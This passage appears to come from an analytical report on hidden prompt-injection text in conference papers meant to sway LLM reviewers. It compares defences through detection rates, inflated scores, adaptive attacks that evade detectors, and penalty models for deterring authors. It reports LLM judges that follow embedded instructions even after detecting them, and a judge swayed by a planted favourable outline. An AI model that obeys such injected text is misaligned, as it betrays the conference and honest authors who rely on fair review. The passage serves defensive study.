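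Conference organisers have their own reason to keep the text layer. ICML 2026 hid traps in papers to catch rule-breaking reviewers, and these traps fail if the reviewer's chatbot reads only images. *IntraGuard* (2026) studies how conferences can use such traps and warns that instructions embedded with existing methods are easy to strip out of a PDF. If chatbot companies removed all hidden text, they would protect conferences from dishonest authors but make rule-breaking reviewers harder to catch.

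### Looking for suspicious wording

Asking a model to look for instructions in a paper is easier than examining the file, because it needs only the extracted text. Zhou and colleagues tested two versions of this defence with DeepSeek-Chat on 100 papers with hidden text. In the combined defence, the judge looked for manipulative instructions and scored the paper in the same step. In the separate defence, one model removed any instructions it found, and the judge then scored the cleaned paper.

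The table also includes a test in which attackers adapted their hidden text to pass the combined defence. The last two columns count papers whose final ratings were more than 1.5 points above or below their ratings without hidden text, which averaged 7.06.

| Defence | Hidden text | Detected (%) | Average rating | Inflated papers | Marked-down papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fixed | – | 10.00 | – | – |
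| Combined | Fixed | 99 | 7.27 | 25 | 17 |
| Separate | Fixed | 88 | 7.38 | 12 | 0 |
| Separate, detector told it is a reviewer | Fixed | 97 | 7.14 | 3 | 0 |
| Combined | Adaptive | 24 | 8.11 | 30 | 1 |

With the combined defence, 42 of the 100 papers attacked with fixed texts still got a rating well away from their usual one. The detection rate and average rating looked almost perfect, but the average was close to normal partly because the errors cancelled out. The judge gave some papers inflated scores even after finding the instruction, so detection doesn't guarantee that the judge will ignore it.

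Removing the text before scoring solves this problem. The standard separate detector missed 12 hidden texts, and 12 papers kept inflated scores. The version told to act as a reviewer missed 3, and 3 papers kept inflated scores. Because the counts match, the hidden text probably raised the score whenever it reached the judge and had no effect when the detector removed it.

The adaptive texts cut the detection rate from 99% to 24%, but the number of inflated papers rose only from 25 to 30. Part of the rise in the average score came from the judge marking down 1 paper instead of 17. Detection rates alone are therefore a poor measure of how well a defence protects the verdict.

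The adaptive texts also had a smaller effect, raising the average rating by 1.05 points against the combined defence, a little over a third of the 2.94 points the fixed text had added with no defence in place. Of the 76 adaptive texts that escaped detection, only 25 inflated the rating by more than 1.5 points. Text that doesn't look like an instruction seems less likely to be followed as one. Still, nine papers got a perfect 10 with the hidden text undetected.

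Zhou and colleagues didn't test adaptive texts on the separate defence. They also give no false-alarm rate for papers without hidden text, which a conference would need to know before acting on the detector's reports.

Results from other areas suggest that wording-based defences rarely work for long. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass existing defences against prompt injection. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which such attacks bypassed 12 defences and all eight defences, respectively. These studies didn't test LLM judges of papers.

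### From hidden commands to visible persuasion

A spammer whose filter blocks "money" can write "cash". In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014), Li and Vorobeychik argue that the usual cost function gets this wrong. Lowd and Meek's function counts two changes, one word removed and one added, although the message still means the same. Li and Vorobeychik instead group the features that serve the same purpose. If *x* is the message the attacker would like to send, *x*′ the altered one and *F*ᵢ the group of substitutes for feature *i*, the cost is:

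*c*(*x*′, *x*) = Σᵢ min *a*ᵢ |*x*′ⱼ − *x*ᵢ|, with the minimum over the features *j* in *F*ᵢ that the attacker has changed

Replacing "money" with "cash" costs 2 under the old function if each word has a weight of 1, but 0 under the new one, because the altered message contains "cash" just as the original contained "money". In tests on the Enron emails, with misspellings as the substitutes, the new function gave much lower attack costs than the old one, and the difference grew with the size of the groups. A defender who ignores substitutes will therefore overestimate the cost of evasion.

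Li and Vorobeychik's simplest remedy is to build the classifier on the groups, so that "money", "cash" and their misspellings count as one feature. On the Enron emails, this often did much better than existing methods designed for adversaries, but it did relatively poorly on Ling-Spam. A more elaborate method treats the problem as a Stackelberg game in which the defender moves first and attackers have limited budgets for changes and queries. It beat the alternatives on all three collections. It also used more features when attackers could send more queries, since a filter that uses only a few features leaves attackers many substitutes.

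Murray's OCR comparison groups features in this way. White letters, tiny letters and the other hiding methods all leave words in the text layer that are missing from the page, so switching methods doesn't help the author. The list of stock phrases covers its group much less well, because the same request can be worded in many ways.

But an author wants a good review, and visible persuasion can also help get one. If a conference blocks hidden text, the author can rewrite the abstract instead, which costs about a dollar and carries almost no penalty. With the invented values used earlier and a 5% chance of discovery, blocking hidden text lowers the author's best expected gain from 64 to 29, but manipulation is still worthwhile.

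The loss is greater for a hopeless paper. Rewriting typically raises a score by only about a point when it works, while some judges give a 10 to any paper with the right hidden text. If rewriting had a 1% chance of getting a hopeless paper accepted, the expected gain would be 1 and the cost would also be 1, so the author would have no reason to try it. Visible persuasion is therefore a close substitute for hidden text for papers near the threshold but a poor one for papers far below it. Nobody has yet compared submissions before and after a conference introduced scanning, so it isn't known how many authors would switch.

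Detectors offer little help against the visible route. In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) instruct a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the document that follows. If the model fails to repeat the word, something in the document has probably hijacked it. They train this model to be unusually easy to hijack, which makes it a more sensitive detector. They treat the training as a game in which, each round, a simulated attacker searches for injections that fool both the detector and the main model, and the detector then trains on them.

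The method wrongly flagged almost no clean inputs and missed at most 7% of existing attacks. It also worked well against adaptive attacks when the injected task differed from the model's intended task. It was less effective when the two tasks were the same, because the attacker can then change the answer with misleading content, without an instruction. An author who wants a higher score is in this second situation, because scoring is already the judge's task. A rewritten abstract contains no instruction for the method to detect.

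### Making an attempt expensive

A defence can stop hidden text from working without deterring authors from trying it. If software quietly deletes the text, the author loses only the few minutes it took to add, and may as well add it to the next paper in case that conference doesn't check. To deter authors, a conference has to combine detection with a penalty.

Suppose that detection always cancels the acceptance, and let *d* be the share of hidden texts that the conference detects. If *p* is now the chance of a flip when the text goes undetected, hidden text stops being worthwhile when the penalty *S* reaches

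*S* = [*p*(1 − *d*)*V* − *c*] / *d*

With the earlier invented values of 0.9 for *p*, 100 for an acceptance *V* and 1 for preparation *c*, the smallest sufficient penalties are:

| Hidden texts detected (%) | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 25 | 266 |
| 50 | 88 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 99 | None |

Better detection steeply lowers Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues' penalty threshold, the penalty needed to deter an author from hiding text. At a 25% detection rate, the author must stand to lose more than two and a half times the value of an acceptance, while at 90% even a mild penalty is enough.

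Comparing the page with the text layer is the most promising way to reach a high detection rate, because if the software checks every passage, an author can't avoid detection by rewording hidden text. The comparison also gives the conference evidence that a person can verify by looking at the page. Combined with a penalty, it makes an attempt riskier. Reading only page images prevents white-text attacks but leaves no record of who tried them, so the conference can't punish anyone.

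Phrase lists and models that detect instructions mostly change the wording an author needs. They stop authors who copy a well-known text, as several of those caught in 2025 had done. Against an author who knows about the check, they reduce the effect of the hidden text more than they increase the effort of writing it. The same goes for training a judge to ignore blunt commands, because GPT-5 resisted those but still gave higher ratings when the hidden text was a ready-made outline of a favourable review.
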